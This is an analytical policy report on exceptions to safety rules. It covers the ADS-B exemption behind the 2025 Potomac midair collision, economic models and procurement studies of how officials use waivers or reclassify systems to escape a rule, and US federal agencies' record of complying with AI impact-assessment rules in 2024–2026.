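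The expired certificates did not directly cause the collisions. Many covered skills such as air defence, which have little to do with avoiding a tanker, and the crews failed at more basic tasks. The Fitzgerald's watch did not give way to a ship it should have avoided, and the McCain's crew lost track of which console was steering. But an expired certificate means that nobody has checked a crew's skills recently, and the Navy had allowed itself to skip these checks where crews had the least time to practise.

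### The right to fly without broadcasting

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, and did not have to, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had written a national security exception into a civilian safety rule. This is the closest parallel to the AI clauses among the cases that investigators have examined.

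The rule concerns Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its identity, position, altitude and speed once a second. One with ADS-B In can receive those signals and show the pilots what is nearby. In 2010 the FAA required aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B Out by 2020, and every aircraft that had it to keep it on, but did not require ADS-B In. The Defense Department had already objected that the signals would reveal military flights, but the FAA at first made no exception for those flights.

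The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) created the exception in July 2019. The security case for it was strong, because anyone with a cheap receiver or access to a flight-tracking website could follow a counter-terrorism flight or a combat air patrol in real time. GAO had urged the two agencies in 2018 to deal with the risk. The exception let crews stop broadcasting on a sensitive mission for national defence, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement if transmitting could reasonably be expected to compromise the mission's security or endanger people. The FAA put it into effect on the day of publication, without first asking for public comment, because it feared that a long debate would draw attention to the weakness.

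The FAA gave up most of its means of enforcing those two seemingly narrow conditions. It let each agency decide which missions qualified. It approved broad sets of missions and did not intend to review individual flights, so the approval was effectively a class waiver. The FAA checked that it could accommodate the flights safely and kept the power to amend its approvals, but it set no end date or cap on use and did not require agencies to report how often crews flew without transmitting. It reasoned that checking each mission was unnecessary because the exception would not affect safety.

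The FAA also wrote that it did not expect agencies to use the exception routinely. But its list of sensitive missions included VIP transport, which is nearly all that some military units do. If those units used the exception as written, they would use it routinely.

### From the FAA to the cockpit

The Black Hawk belonged to the Army Aviation Brigade at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, which flies senior military and government leaders around Washington. Braman (2025), in *Statement by Brigadier General Matthew W. Braman*, told a Senate subcommittee that Army policy allowed silent flights only for sensitive or classified missions. The decision belonged to a commander with authority to approve moderate risks, who at the time could delegate it to an officer with authority to approve only low risks. So although the FAA had insisted on dealing with the Pentagon at the highest level, an officer at one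 of the lowest levels could decide on individual flights.

The brigade then made that judgement standard procedure. Crews were not to broadcast on missions or change transponder modes in flight, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates air accidents. A crew that started a flight without broadcasting was supposed to finish it that way, even if the sensitive part was over and the crew was approaching an airport.

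In June 2023 the Pentagon told Eleanor Holmes Norton, Washington's delegate in Congress, in a letter that this brigade and a Marine helicopter squadron flew "100 percent of their missions with the ADS-B off". After the collision, Senator Maria Cantwell quoted the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The DOD helicopter involved in January’s fatal DCA accident was not transmitting*. She added that her office had heard of flights without ADS-B transmissions over funerals at Arlington Cemetery and at a recruiting event at Howard University.

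The Army distinguishes missions from flights, and under questioning by senators, Braman accepted the 100% figure for missions but not for everything the unit flew. About 80% of the brigade's 5,800 flying hours a year went on rehearsals, exercises and proficiency flights, according to his written statement. That leaves roughly 1,160 hours of directed missions. The letter therefore shows that the unit applied the exception to all of its missions without reviewing them individually, but it does not show how the unit treated the rest of its flying.

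The flight that ended in the Potomac was among those four-fifths because it was a pilot's annual evaluation. The Pentagon still considered it sensitive because of its route and landing sites. This view had some basis, since rehearsing a secret route could reveal it, but by the same reasoning a great deal of training can qualify as sensitive. Two months after the collision, the Army was still trying to establish how often the brigade flew without broadcasting and whether it had applied the policy correctly.

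### What the investigators found

NTSB chair Homendy (2026) wrote in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that about eight minutes before the collision, the crew appears to have gone against the brigade's procedure and switched the transponder to the mode that should have turned on ADS-B Out. The transponder still sent no ADS-B Out signal because the broadcast function was off and its time source was set wrongly, probably since the Army installed the unit in April 2023.

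A test after installation should have caught the fault, and the Army had no recurring check that would have caught it later. Several other helicopters in the battalion had the same wrong time setting. The NTSB blamed the missing checks, but the exception probably helped hide the problem too, since a crew that normally flies without broadcasting has little chance of noticing a broken transmitter. The exception was supposed to let commanders choose whether to broadcast, but this helicopter had been unable to broadcast for nearly two years without anyone knowing.

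The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision. The controller could see the helicopter on radar, and a broadcast would not have triggered the tower's collision alert noticeably sooner. The jet could not have received the signal because it had no ADS-B In. Investigators put far more weight on a helicopter route that passed about 75 feet below the approach path to one runway, a controller working two positions at once, and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other in the dark. The evidence does not show that the exception caused the 67 deaths.

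However, the finding depends on a second gap, the jet's lack of alerts based on ADS-B. The NTSB simulated the last minute with these alerts and found that the jet's pilots would have heard a first warning 59 seconds before impact and another at 35 seconds, each giving the helicopter's direction and distance. The warning they actually received came about 19 seconds before impact and gave neither. Such systems work best when every aircraft broadcasts, but two months before the collision, the FAA had told the NTSB that it would not extend the ADS-B requirements. When one half of a safety system is missing, waiving the other half appears harmless, and investigators can truthfully report that the waiver made no difference.

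The NTSB criticised the brigade's rule against switching the broadcast on in flight because it made military aircraft harder for others to detect, even when they were not on sensitive missions. The brigade's commander had justified the rule by saying that changing modes kept pilots looking down for too long, but according to the helicopter's manual and a former instructor pilot, it took two button pushes. Anyone with the manual could have checked the Army's justification, but apparently no one challenged it until after the accident, which killed 67 people.

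The NTSB applied Vaughan's idea to a different practice, letting helicopter pilots stay clear of airliners by eye. Controllers routinely approved requests to do this, and one Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered a traffic warning before he had seen the aircraft if he knew it was far away. Radar data show that between January 2018 and February 2025, on flights that ended safely, this practice brought helicopters on the two routes involved within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times.

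Waivers that don't lead to an accident seldom leave evidence of this kind, and here it existed for years before anyone used it. The House Oversight Committee (2025) cites an FAA count of only 30 near midair collisions around the airport since 1987, a third of them involving military aircraft. The FAA count and the radar totals use different definitions, and the FAA count depends on people filing reports. The radar totals do not separate helicopters that were broadcasting from those that were not, so they can't show how much the exception added to the risk.

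### Congress and the exception

Soon after the collision, the Army began requiring a more senior officer to approve silent flights. At the March 2025 hearing, Braman confirmed that the Army still allowed them near the airport, which Senator Ted Cruz called "shocking and deeply unacceptable", according to News From The States. The FAA and the Pentagon later agreed that military aircraft in the region would broadcast.

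Congress then nearly undid this with a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section lets military helicopters train in Washington's airspace under a waiver. Telling Congress about extended waivers can prompt legislators to ask questions, but the NTSB had warned that it would not make the flights safe, as AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision* reported.

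That same month the Senate unanimously passed a bill in the other direction, the U.S. Senate's *Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform Act*, or ROTOR Act. It would keep the exception but define a sensitive mission narrowly. Routine flights, proficiency flights and non-classified flights would no longer count, nor would flights for officials below the Cabinet or the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Agencies would have to:

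- tell air traffic control before each silent flight;
- notify four congressional committees every month of such missions in the busiest airspace;
- give the FAA a quarterly list of them, flight by flight, with a classified annex where necessary.

The FAA would have to alert Congress if an agency used the exception five or more times in a month. Had that requirement been in place, Congress would have learned within weeks about a unit that flew all its missions without broadcasting its position, years before the collision.

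The House passed its own bill in April 2026, and the military terms proved the hardest to settle. By mid-November negotiators had agreed on terms for civilian aircraft but not military ones (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a full agreement on 7 December. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would lose the exception at once, and the FAA would have to review every remaining exception each year (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). The Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight. The committee's description of the deal does not list the Senate's monthly notices, flight-by-flight reports or exclusion of non-classified flights, so negotiators may have dropped these to reach agreement.

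Special mission aircraft keep an exception under the ROTOR Act deal, according to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). On the day of the announcement, the bill still needed a vote in both chambers, and its supporters hoped to attach it to a spending package, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC* (2026).

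The deal would also require ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them, on most aircraft in busy airspace by the end of 2031. Any remaining exceptions would then be more dangerous, because pilots may come to trust a display that could omit an aircraft that isn't broadcasting.

GAO would have to compare how often agencies used the exception before and after the change. Because the FAA never asked for a count of silent flights, GAO may have to reconstruct the earlier figure from old radar data.

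## Models and statistical studies of how officials use exceptions

The commanders of the Army brigade that flew all its missions without broadcasting faced almost no burden in using their exception. Accident reports and audits can document such habits, but they rarely explain why an official signs a waiver in one case, keeps the safeguard in another and reclassifies the system in a third. Economists have modelled these choices, and some have studied them in tens of thousands of government contracts.

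### One official's decision

A small model needs four quantities. The agency's mission gains a benefit *b* if a system goes ahead without a safeguard, and people suffer a harm *h*, many of them outside the agency. The official bears only a share *s* of that harm, through blame, a stalled career or plain concern for the people affected. Getting the waiver also costs the official *c* in time, paperwork and exposure. The official therefore waives when

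b > s × h + c

For everyone taken together, a waiver is worth it when b > h.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that benefits range evenly from 0 to 20 across cases, that the harm is always 10, and that the official bears a fifth of it. If using a waiver places a burden of 1 on the official, the official will use one whenever the benefit exceeds 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3, which happens in 85% of cases. The benefit exceeds the harm in only 50% of cases, so 35% of cases end in a waiver that does more harm than good. If the burden is 8, the threshold rises to 10 and the official's choices match the public interest. The right burden is (1 − s) × h, where s is the official's share of the harm and h is the total harm. This equals the part of the harm that the official does not bear.

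Some waivers can be mistakes even when the total number looks plausible. If the harm also ranges evenly from 0 to 20, independently of the benefit, and the cost stays at 8, the official again waives in 50% of cases and a waiver is again worth it in 50%, but these are no longer the same cases. In 10% of all cases the official waives a safeguard that should have stayed, and in another 10% keeps one that should have been waived. Every mistaken waiver involves a harm above 10, because a flat cost discourages waivers with small benefits but does little to prevent those with large harms.

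It also matters who bears the burden of a waiver. If waivers are no burden to the official, the average gain (benefit minus harm, or zero where the safeguard stays) is 0.9 per case. If the burden is 8, the average gain is 2.5. But if that 8 is staff time spent on forms, taxpayers lose it too. Officials then use waivers in half the cases, so the lost time averages 4 per case and turns the gain of 2.5 into a loss of 1.5, which is worse than allowing no waivers at all. A burden works best when the official feels it and the public does not pay for it, as with a personal signature or an awkward question from a legislator. Vought's AI clause imposes both kinds of burden, although a risk assessment can be worth the time if it reveals a harm that nobody had noticed.

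### When reclassifying costs less

Suppose the official can instead reclassify the system, which reduces the official's utility by 3 and causes the same loss of safeguards. The official chooses whichever option reduces utility less.

| Cost of a waiver | Reclassification | Cases waived | Cases reclassified | Safeguard lost | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | 85% | 0% | 85% | 1.28 |
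| 8 | Not possible | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 2.9 | Costs 3 | 75.5% | 0% | 75.5% | 1.85 |
| 8 | Costs 3 | 0% | 75% | 75% | 1.88 |

In this model, raising the burden of a waiver from 1 to 8 reduces recorded waivers from 85% of cases to none, but officials still escape the rule in 75% of cases. They switch to reclassifying once the burden of a waiver exceeds 3. Protection is almost the same on either side of that point, but just below it the overseer can read a file on nearly every lost safeguard, while just above it there are no waiver files. So while reclassifying stays easy, it is best to keep waivers slightly less burdensome than reclassifying. Protection improves further only if both become more burdensome.

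The complete switch from waivers to reclassification depends on every official facing the same cost of reclassifying, but in practice some systems are hard to reclassify. Suppose that half of all systems can be reclassified at a cost of 3, while the rest, such as face-matching tools that the rules presume to be high-impact, would cost 15. If a waiver costs 8, officials would waive the safeguard in 25% of all cases and reclassify in 37.5%, so the safeguard would be lost in 62.5%. There would be half as many recorded waivers as if reclassification were impossible, but the safeguard would be lost more often.

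The model also assumes that reclassification always succeeds and that nobody reverses it. If reviewers overturned enough bad notices to bring the expected cost up to 8, escapes would return to 50%. The exact percentages depend on benefits being spread evenly, and they would be lower if most agencies had little to gain from skipping a safeguard. The results depend most on the low value of *s*. An official who felt all of the harm would choose correctly with no paperwork, and every added cost would then block worthwhile waivers. The model leaves out honest reclassification of systems that never belonged under the rule.

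### Why an escape clause can beat a rigid rule

The burden in this model falls equally on good and bad requests. Economists have mostly studied a more selective method, checking whether the claimed need is real. Robert Townsend modelled this for loans in 1979, with a lender who pays to inspect the accounts of a borrower who reports being unable to repay in full. Other economists have studied how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but is tempted to overdo things. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos showed in 2006 that the best answer is often a simple limit with free choice inside it.

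*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) combined the two. In its model, a principal, such as a legislature, sets rules for an agent who is better informed but biased towards higher actions, such as spending more. If verification is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely below the threshold. An agent with an extreme need can ask for verification and, if the need is real, take the action that fits it. When verification costs more, the best rule may require it only in intermediate cases.

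In the invented example, the verified exit relies on a checker who learns the true benefit and harm of each requested waiver and approves only those whose benefit exceeds their harm. Each check reduces the gain by *k*. Officials who expect an honest check ask only in the 50% of cases that deserve approval, so the average gain is 2.5 − 0.5*k*, compared with 0 under a rigid rule and 0.9 with free waivers. The verified exit beats free waivers if *k* is below 3.2 and the rigid rule if *k* is below 5. If the harm is 12 instead of 10, free waivers produce an average loss of 0.7, which makes them worse than the rigid rule, and the verified exit beats both if *k* is below 4.

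National security makes *k* large, because the checker needs a clearance, access to the system and enough knowledge to doubt the agency's account. It also gives rule-makers a reason to let the agency check itself. Vought's clause does this, because the Chief AI Officer works for the agency. The EU's derogation is closer to the theory because an outside regulator grants it.

Trade agreements have used such clauses for decades. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in this way. A government may set any tariff below its negotiated cap, but it can exceed the cap only if it verifies the circumstances that justify doing so. Governments have also substituted one exit from trade rules for another. Under the earlier trade treaty, the GATT, a government could use an escape clause to protect an industry from a surge of imports,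 but it had to treat all suppliers alike and risked retaliation if it offered them no compensation. Many governments instead pressed exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily", as the United States did with Japanese car makers in 1981. From 1995, the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards banned such deals and protected many users of the escape clause from retaliation for up to three years. It thus discouraged the unofficial exit and encouraged the recorded one at the same time, in line with the model above. Substitution continued, though, because governments still use anti-dumping duties, which have easier tests, far more often than the escape clause.

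*Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2019) models a government that can always break its deficit limit and faces only limited penalties. Under certain conditions on how needs are distributed, the best rule is a firm limit that triggers the largest available penalty whenever the government breaks it. This rule deliberately lets governments facing severe shocks break the limit and accept the penalty, but only if penalties are weak and such shocks are rare. An AI rule is similar in that OMB cannot fine an agency. A few open breaches in real emergencies may therefore be tolerable. Frequent breaches would not fit the theory, because monthly emergencies are part of ordinary work and the rule should provide for them.

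### Drift towards the edge

Escape clause theory treats each request as a separate event, whereas the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen studied how behaviour changes over years. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes a workplace as a space with three edges, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push staff away from the financial edge, and staff move away from the workload edge by looking for easier ways to work. Staff also have to vary their work in small ways every day because no set of instructions fits every situation, and the two pressures make these variations drift towards the edge of safety.

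Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. His diagram traces the causes to a shipyard that added weight, managers who carried excess passengers, a transfer to a port with an awkward berth, a changed docking procedure and time pressure on the crew. People in different departments made these decisions to save time or money, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. He argued that without that day's trigger, a different one would very likely have caused the accident at another time.

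He thought systems with several layers of protection drift more easily because removing one layer has no visible effect. How close an official is to an accident then depends on which other layers others have already removed. The missing ADS-B broadcast over the Potomac fits this pattern well, since its absence made no difference only because the jet had no receiver. In the waiver model, *h* therefore grows as other safeguards are removed, and no single applicant has reason to notice.

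Drift can also change what officials believe and how burdensome they find a waiver. In the version of the model with a burden of 8 and no reclassification, officials waive in 50% of cases. If years without an accident persuade them that the harm is zero, they waive in 60%. If the paperwork also becomes so familiar that the burden falls to 1, they waive in 95%. Most of the increase comes from the familiar paperwork, which is a reason to worry about the ready-made justification forms that GAO found in contract files.

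Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins or safety campaigns would work well, because people tend to use up a wider margin by working closer to the new limit, and a campaign helps only for as long as it counters the other pressures. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation explicit and visible, and to let people learn to handle it. For waivers, that would mean showing each official how many safeguards a system has already lost. But his evidence consisted largely of major accidents that investigators had already explained, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it has the same hindsight problem as Vaughan's account of Challenger. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns his description into a computer simulation and reproduces the slide towards danger. This shows that his account is internally consistent, but only data from real organisations could establish how many of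 them drift.

### Contracts just below the line

Purchasing data offer a direct test of whether officials look for the easiest way around a rule. Many purchasing rules start at a fixed contract value, with an exclusion for contracts below it. If officials ignored this threshold, the number of contracts would change smoothly as values rose. If they shrink purchases to avoid the rule, contracts pile up just below the threshold and thin out just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Shrinking a purchase this way closely resembles reclassification, because the official changes the purchase to fit a category with fewer requirements.

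*Rules versus discretion in public procurement* (Carril, 2021) uses records of US federal contracts from fiscal 2006 to 2016, excluding research contracts and orders under framework agreements. Below a threshold, offices could use simplified procedures with much less paperwork and oversight. The government raised that threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal 2011. Contracts clustered at $100,000 before the change and at $150,000 afterwards, so a preference for round numbers alone can't explain the clustering.

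Carril found little sign that officials produced this pattern by splitting large purchases in two, which the regulation forbids. The bunching looked almost identical among offices that had bought only once from a given firm that year. If offices had been splitting purchases, they would also have signed fewer contracts once the threshold rose, but the offices with the most bunching signed more.

He then estimated how many contracts officials would have signed if the threshold had stayed at $100,000, using contracts far from the threshold to account for budget changes. The higher threshold led to about 4,095 more contracts a year and over $500 million in extra annual spending. These purchases, which offices would otherwise have abandoned, made up about two-thirds of the increase in contracts above $100,000. Offices would have made the other third anyway, but trimmed them to stay under the old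 threshold. When he ran the same method on years in which the threshold did not move, it showed almost no effect, as expected.

So a demanding rule changes behaviour in ways that waiver counts would not show. Some of the abandoned purchases were probably wasteful and others useful. The same would be true of AI tools that agencies gave up to avoid impact assessments.

Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, studied a rule with a national security exemption. Since 2001, US agencies have had to advertise on a government website any contract they expect to exceed $25,000. They may skip the advertisement if it would compromise national security, is impracticable, or is not in the government's interest. The sample was about 86,000 competitive Defense Department contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000, from fiscal 2015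 to 2019.

Officials advertised about 30% of contracts just below the $25,000 threshold, where advertising is voluntary, and only about 50% just above it. Bunching was modest, with 12% more unadvertised contracts just under the threshold than a smooth pattern would produce. This fits the idea that officials choose the easiest way to avoid advertising, because few need to shrink a purchase when they can cite an exemption or simply not advertise. But the data cannot be used to distinguish proper exemptions from misuse or neglect. Some contracts above the threshold may also have been exempt because the rule applies to the expected price, which officials had put below $25,000.

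A reform in the Czech Republic let public bodies choose which firms to invite for contracts below certain new thresholds. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contracts then bunched just below those thresholds, mainly in construction and services and less in goods. The study compared the distribution of contract values before and after the reform. An earlier version, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, explains that this separates the effect of the new thresholds from permanent features of the data. Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to an anonymous firm, one that can hide its owners. That doesn't prove corruption in any one case, but an honest official in a hurry has no obvious reason to prefer a firm with hidden owners.

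### When discretion improved the results

Other studies found that officials with more freedom made better purchases. Carril compared contracts worth $100,000 to $150,000 before and after they qualified for the simplified procedures, controlling for the product and the purchasing office.

| Measure | Change under lighter rules |
|---|---|
| Contract changes after award | 0.07 fewer per contract (7.5%) |
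| Cost overruns | $2,800 lower (32%) |
| Delays | 5.7 days shorter (7%) |
| Probability of termination | 0.1 percentage points lower (7.5%) |
| Share awarded in the last week of the fiscal year, when offices tend to spend carelessly | 0.88 percentage points lower (10%) |

Every measure improved, but the improvement in a combined index was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations. Part of it could come from a change in which purchases took place. Carril thinks this is unlikely, because any benefit of strict rules should come from screening out bad purchases, so removing the rules should have made the average purchase worse.

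He also estimated his own model of officials and vendors, which is the closest anyone has come to measuring *c*. Complying with the full rules cost the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract, a large sum for a $150,000 purchase. He estimated that officials who shared their agency's goals led more than 82% of transactions. Given these estimates, he put the best threshold for the agencies at $345,000. He used the agencies' valuation of a purchase because he could not estimate how much citizens valued it.

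In the Defense Department study, advertising contracts brought in about 60% more bids and cut prices by 6%. But it also made cost overruns 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely, mostly because it attracted different firms, some of which did the work badly. The worse performance was concentrated in the most complex quarter of purchases. Carril and colleagues calculated that requiring advertising for nearly all simple goods and little of it for complex purchases would save $104 million a year, or 1.5% of the costs involved. AI software is probably a complex purchase, so waiving open competition may be easier to defend for it than for lumber or fuel.

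In Italy, public works above a certain value must go to an open auction, while for smaller works officials may restrict who bids. *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares projects just above and just below this threshold, using regression discontinuity. Where officials had more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but results were no worse and may have been better. This held after allowing for differences in local corruption, social capital and court efficiency. Repeat wins can reflect favouritism or officials' trust in firms that did their last job well.

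Palguta and Pertold's work raises a difficulty for regression discontinuity, which assumes that projects on either side of a threshold are alike. That assumption fails if officials choose which side a project falls on. Coviello, Guglielmo and their co-author on the Italian study, joined by Clarissa Lotti, found such behaviour in Italy too. *Procurement with Manipulation* reported substantial bunching of public works projects below the thresholds, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. There, manipulation reduced delays and overruns, and a reform that made it harder worsened results. In a VoxEU column, the same team suggested that Italy's rules were strict enough for evasion to improve quality, although it also created more room for abuse. Czech and Italian officials manipulated contract values in much the same way, with apparently opposite consequences,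 so a reviewer cannot tell from bunching alone whether the manipulation helped or harmed.

Giving officials more discretion may increase corruption only slightly. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, by Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, uses a confidential Italian database of firms and officials under investigation for corruption. They found that a large rise in discretionary procedures during the 2000s brought only a minimal rise in the auctions that suspect firms won. However, the database covers only corruption that investigators suspected.

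These results are consistent with the waiver model if *s* is high. An official who awards a contract badly has to deal with the late delivery and the overrun, and so bears much of the harm. If the share is 0.8 instead of 0.2 and waivers require no paperwork, the official waives in 60% of cases, close to the right 50%, and the average gain is 2.4. A paperwork cost of 8, which corrects an official whose share is 0.2, would here cut waivers to 20%, block three-fifths of the worthwhile ones and reduce the gain to 1.6.

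AI safeguards often protect people whom the official will never meet. A traveller whom border software misidentifies may miss a flight or spend hours in detention, and the agency may never learn that the match was wrong. A commander choosing a vehicle for his own troops, by contrast, will hear about every failure. The purchasing studies measured prices, delays, overruns and suspect winners, which matter to the buyer or the taxpayer, but they did not measure harm to third parties. They are therefore better evidence about the commander's decisions than about the border official's.

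## The record of AI waivers so far

Under the waiver model, officials will sign few waivers when reclassifying a system is easier than waiving a safeguard. US agencies have faced two deadlines for bringing their riskier AI systems under the rules, in December 2024 and April 2026, and the public record contains one clear waiver across both. That fits the model, but agencies would also sign few waivers if they had met the requirements. Testing the model therefore also requires counting the other ways around the rules, such as reclassification.

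### Extensions in December 2024

Shalanda Young's memorandum of March 2024 set the first deadline. From 1 December, agencies had to stop using any AI system that affected people's rights or safety and lacked the required safeguards. The government-wide list released by the White House in December contained 1,757 uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*. Agencies had flagged 227 of them as affecting rights or safety, and 145 of those were at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

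OMB gave 206 of the 227, or 91%, an extension of up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. Agencies often wanted the time for independent evaluations and to mitigate new risks. The official account, *AI in Action*, says OMB granted extensions "in select cases", which understates how common they were.

According to the same account, agencies had nonetheless completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70% by 16 December. Nearly half of the uses affecting rights had a way to appeal or opt out. These figures are compatible with the extensions because a system complied only if it had every safeguard. If agencies had finished each of eight safeguards for 80% of systems, and the missing safeguards were distributed at random, only 17% of systems would have had all eight.

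The 91% may be too high, because the 2024 inventory later grew to 351 flagged uses. If OMB extended none of the late additions, the share was 59%.

Extensions were better than waivers in some ways, because an office outside the agency granted them, they had end dates, and the agency still had to put the safeguards in place. But at this scale they mostly postponed the rule, and Vought's new deadline of 3 April 2026 postponed it further, to at least four months after the latest date OMB's extensions could have reached.

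Agencies that could get an extension had little reason to want a waiver. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, had issued none when it published its *AI compliance plan* (2025) under Young's rules. GSA also had a stricter process than OMB's, requiring approval from an AI governance board as well as the Chief AI Officer. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) calls Vought's ground for waivers broader than Young's. However, GSA's plan already allowed waivers where a requirement would be an "unacceptable barrier to critical agency operations", so looser wording is unlikely to explain any later change.

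### Fewer systems with the stricter label

For 2025, 41 agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the number of uses with the stricter label rose from 351 to 445, while their share of all reported uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

Part of the fall comes from a change in what NASA counts. NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, because it began to include research projects, it told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only one of the 425 was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 high-impact share would be about 13.9%.

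Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the 32 help FBI field offices triage threats. Eight other uses gained the label. In more than half of the downgrades, agencies reasoned that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. If they applied that wording, their test was narrower than Vought's, under which the output need only be *a* principal basis.

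Brookings could match only part of the inventory because some agencies do not give their AI uses stable identification numbers. If an agency renamed a tool, that tool would drop out of the comparison, so Brookings may have missed some downgrades.

The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 AI uses, more than any other agency, and labelled two of them high-impact. That share is low next to VA's 215 of 367, though a health department may use most of its AI for paperwork. FedScoop found that the few uses the department had flagged in 2024 all lost the label. One was a project with the data company Palantir to analyse border records about the parents and guardians of separated children. FedScoop could not tell whether the department had misclassified anything.

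The 2025 inventory also added a category for uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that officials determined were not, and agencies put 110 uses in it. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said that it is often hard to tell whether an AI output was a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it played any part.

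One of the 46 determinations at DHS shows the difficulty. ICE uses a Palantir tool called ELITE, which extracts information from records such as warrants to help officers find people to arrest or deport. DHS reasoned that the tool is not high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data", according to FedScoop. Officers still decide what to do with an address, but it may determine whose door they knock on, and an error would affect whoever lives there.

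### Before the April deadline

Agencies also had to report on the safeguards for each high-impact system in use. Brookings found that more than 85% of these systems lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tabulation of OMB's file, shows what agencies reported for all 445:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
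|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The blanks are less serious than they look because OMB required answers only for fully deployed systems, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. The file also predates the updates that agencies made around the deadline. Still, agencies had finished an impact assessment for only 29% of the systems with an answer.

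That is hard to reconcile with the 80% that agencies reported in December 2024. The two lists contain different systems, and some old assessments may no longer have counted. Langevin notes that an assessment under Vought's memorandum must include a cost analysis and the signature of someone who accepts the risk. Agencies may have had to reopen assessments they had already completed.

Agencies can also drop a safeguard without a waiver by answering "not applicable". They gave that answer about the appeal process for 34 systems, and reported having an appeal process for fewer than half that many. Some of these answers are presumably right, since one of the phrases agencies used was "Appeal Precluded by Law". But answering "not applicable" also lets an official avoid the paperwork of a waiver.

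The Justice Department had 114 high-impact AI uses, including nine at the FBI, which had not completed an impact assessment for any of them, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The department said it was working on the requirements and had withheld some information on legal grounds.

### What agencies did in April 2026

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what its reporters learned when they contacted 28 agencies about the deadline of 3 April 2026:

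| Agency | Response by mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed systems; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact system; said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and its independent review as not done |
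| State | Retired one system; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Energy | Changed both of its deployed high-impact systems to "not high-impact" |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Changed one system to "not high-impact"; had not finished the safeguards for its one remaining deployed system |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update |

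VA is the best evidence that the rule can work as written. It had far more high-impact systems than any other agency, including tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it reported on all of those in use. However, VA's answers are self-reported, and Friedler noted that it had given the public more detail about its safeguards in 2024.

The four systems that VA moved back to "pre-deployment" may also be a success, because the rule is supposed to make agencies stop using tools they cannot test. Labor described its own pauses that way. But "pre-deployment" is only a label in the inventory. If clinicians kept using a tool after VA relabeled it, the change removed the safeguards without reducing the risk. The inventory does not show whether clinicians stopped using the tools.

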